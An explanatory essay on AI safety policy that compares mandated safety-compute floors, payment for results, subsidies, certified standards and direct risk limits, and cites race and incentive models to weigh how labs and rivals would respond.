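A lab receives the same credit for a wasteful experiment as for an important discovery. If the example lab's safety team learned to run its experiments on half the chips, the lab would have to find another 2.5 units of safety work or fall below the required minimum. The rule would penalise efficiency that the lab rewards everywhere else. Managers may also treat the minimum as a target, as some Indian companies apparently did with their required social spending.

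Paying only for results also means that the lab must finance research that may fail. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied, because its costs come early and much of the benefit goes to others. Governments give research grants for the same reason. A lab near insolvency is especially unlikely to pay for a project that might help its competitors in three years, so a floor could protect work that payment for results would not.

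### Slowing down at the wrong time

The AI Futures Project also criticises its own compute floors because a constant limit on capability research adds most of the extra time at low capability levels, when the risk is lowest. Extra time is worth more later, partly because stronger AI can help with safety research.

In Gan's equations, the takeoff lasts about 28 months instead of 18 if capability research falls from 50 percent of compute to 10, the effective level the AI Futures Project expects under its floors. But more than nine of the ten extra months come in the first half of the capability scale, which accounts for only a quarter of the danger at full speed. Progress there is already slow, because early models help less with research and the lab has far fewer chips than in the second half.

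In Gan's model, the best time for extra safety research is early, while the AI Futures Project most wants to slow capability research late. One constant percentage can't do both well. This is an objection to slowing capability research by a constant amount, and it doesn't apply to safety compute taken from customers. The case for early safety research also depends on lessons from weak models still applying to strong ones, and it could reverse if stronger models made safety research more than about three times as productive during the takeoff.

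### How rivals respond

A lab that must meet a floor for safety research can still take compute from customer service and speed up capability research as well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for commercial leadership. When every lab has to give 25 percent of its compute to safety, each raises capability research from 50 to 75 percent, using all the compute the rule leaves. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, but it would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had kept capability research at 50 percent.

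With the same safety share and a common limit on capability research, the probability is 4.1 percent. The limit accounts for nearly all of the reduction, because the probability is 5.8 percent even with a safety share of only 5 percent. But the limit is extreme. At the 5 percent share, it leaves 0.06 percent of compute for capability research and lengthens the takeoff to 69 months.

The model probably exaggerates how far labs would go, because labs in the model lose nothing by abandoning their customers. A rescued lab with debts to repay could not abandon its customers. A rescue also binds only one lab. If one of the three labs adopted a 25 percent safety share and none changed its pace, the same equations would give a probability of about 68 percent. Publishing the research could lower that probability further by helping the other two labs.

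### Subsidies and certified standards

A rescue is itself a subsidy, and cheap compute doesn't necessarily make a lab safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Let X<sub>s</sub> and X<sub>p</sub> be the two amounts. Performance p and the odds of avoiding a disaster s are

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta},$$

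where A and B are constants, α and β measure how well each kind of work scales with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely only if α is greater than θβ. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling both uses of compute lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 16 percent.

Helping a weaker competitor can be worse than helping the leader when better performance makes safety much harder. Such help narrows the gap between the two, which gives both more reason to cut corners on safety. Since a failing lab may well be the weaker competitor, this is an argument for attaching conditions to its rescue. The model can't be used to compare a rescue with letting the lab close, because developers in it never leave the race.

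*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of follow-up work with Trager and Emery-Xu, compares three policies:

- a subsidy that developers can use only for safety research;
- a subsidy on all spending for developers that an outside auditor certifies will meet a safety threshold;
- a penalty for developers that fail to meet the threshold.

A safety-only subsidy, a certified subsidy and a penalty all promote safety better than a subsidy developers can use as they like. The certified subsidy and the penalty can be "significantly more effective" than the safety-only subsidy, both in cost and in the safety they produce.

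The safety-only subsidy is the closest of these to a required share, although it lowers the price of safety research and lets the developer decide how much to buy. Certification does better partly because the model assumes a known formula linking compute to safety, which lets an auditor calculate from a spending plan how safe the developer will be. No such formula exists for frontier AI models.

Penalties are also harder to use in a rescue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines raise safety investment without public money, but reduce profits and might slow adoption. Rewards avoid these drawbacks. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a technology race and finds that rewarding developers who follow safety measures can speed up development while keeping their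 choices safe. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes tax credits and advantages in government purchasing. An ordinary tax credit would do little for a failing lab with no taxable profit, but a rescuer can offer a similar reward by releasing the next instalment of funding when the lab meets a standard.

### A floor or a limit on risk

The AI Futures Project thinks a direct limit on risk would be the best rule if a government could run it well. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates, for example at a 1 percent existential risk per month. A company could then comply by withdrawing a model that misbehaves, choosing a safer but more expensive design, or monitoring its agents more closely. Under a mandated safety research share, it might get no credit for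 any of these steps.

The estimates are matters of judgement, so a single assessor can change the result. Suppose three assessors put a lab's monthly risk at 0.5, 0.8 and 3 percent. Their average is 1.4 percent, so the lab is in breach, but without the third assessor it would be 0.65 percent and the lab would comply. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use higher ones to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project considers compute rules harder to abuse this way, because a false count of chips is easier to expose than a biased opinion.

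| Rule | How easily an outsider can verify it | How close it is to the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute or spending | Easiest for totals, harder for the purpose of the work | Furthest, because it measures effort |
| Payment for test results | Easy to score, but capability gains can raise many safety scores | Closer, if the test measures a real danger |
| Certified standard or risk limit | Hardest, because it depends on forecasts | Closest |

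A risk limit would reward a company for keeping near-term danger low, but the AI Futures Project warns that the company might neglect long-run safety research. That research is what a floor is best suited to protect, but a lab could meet the floor and still release a dangerous model. A defender of the floor could therefore keep a modest one for long-run research and make each major release depend on an outside risk assessment.
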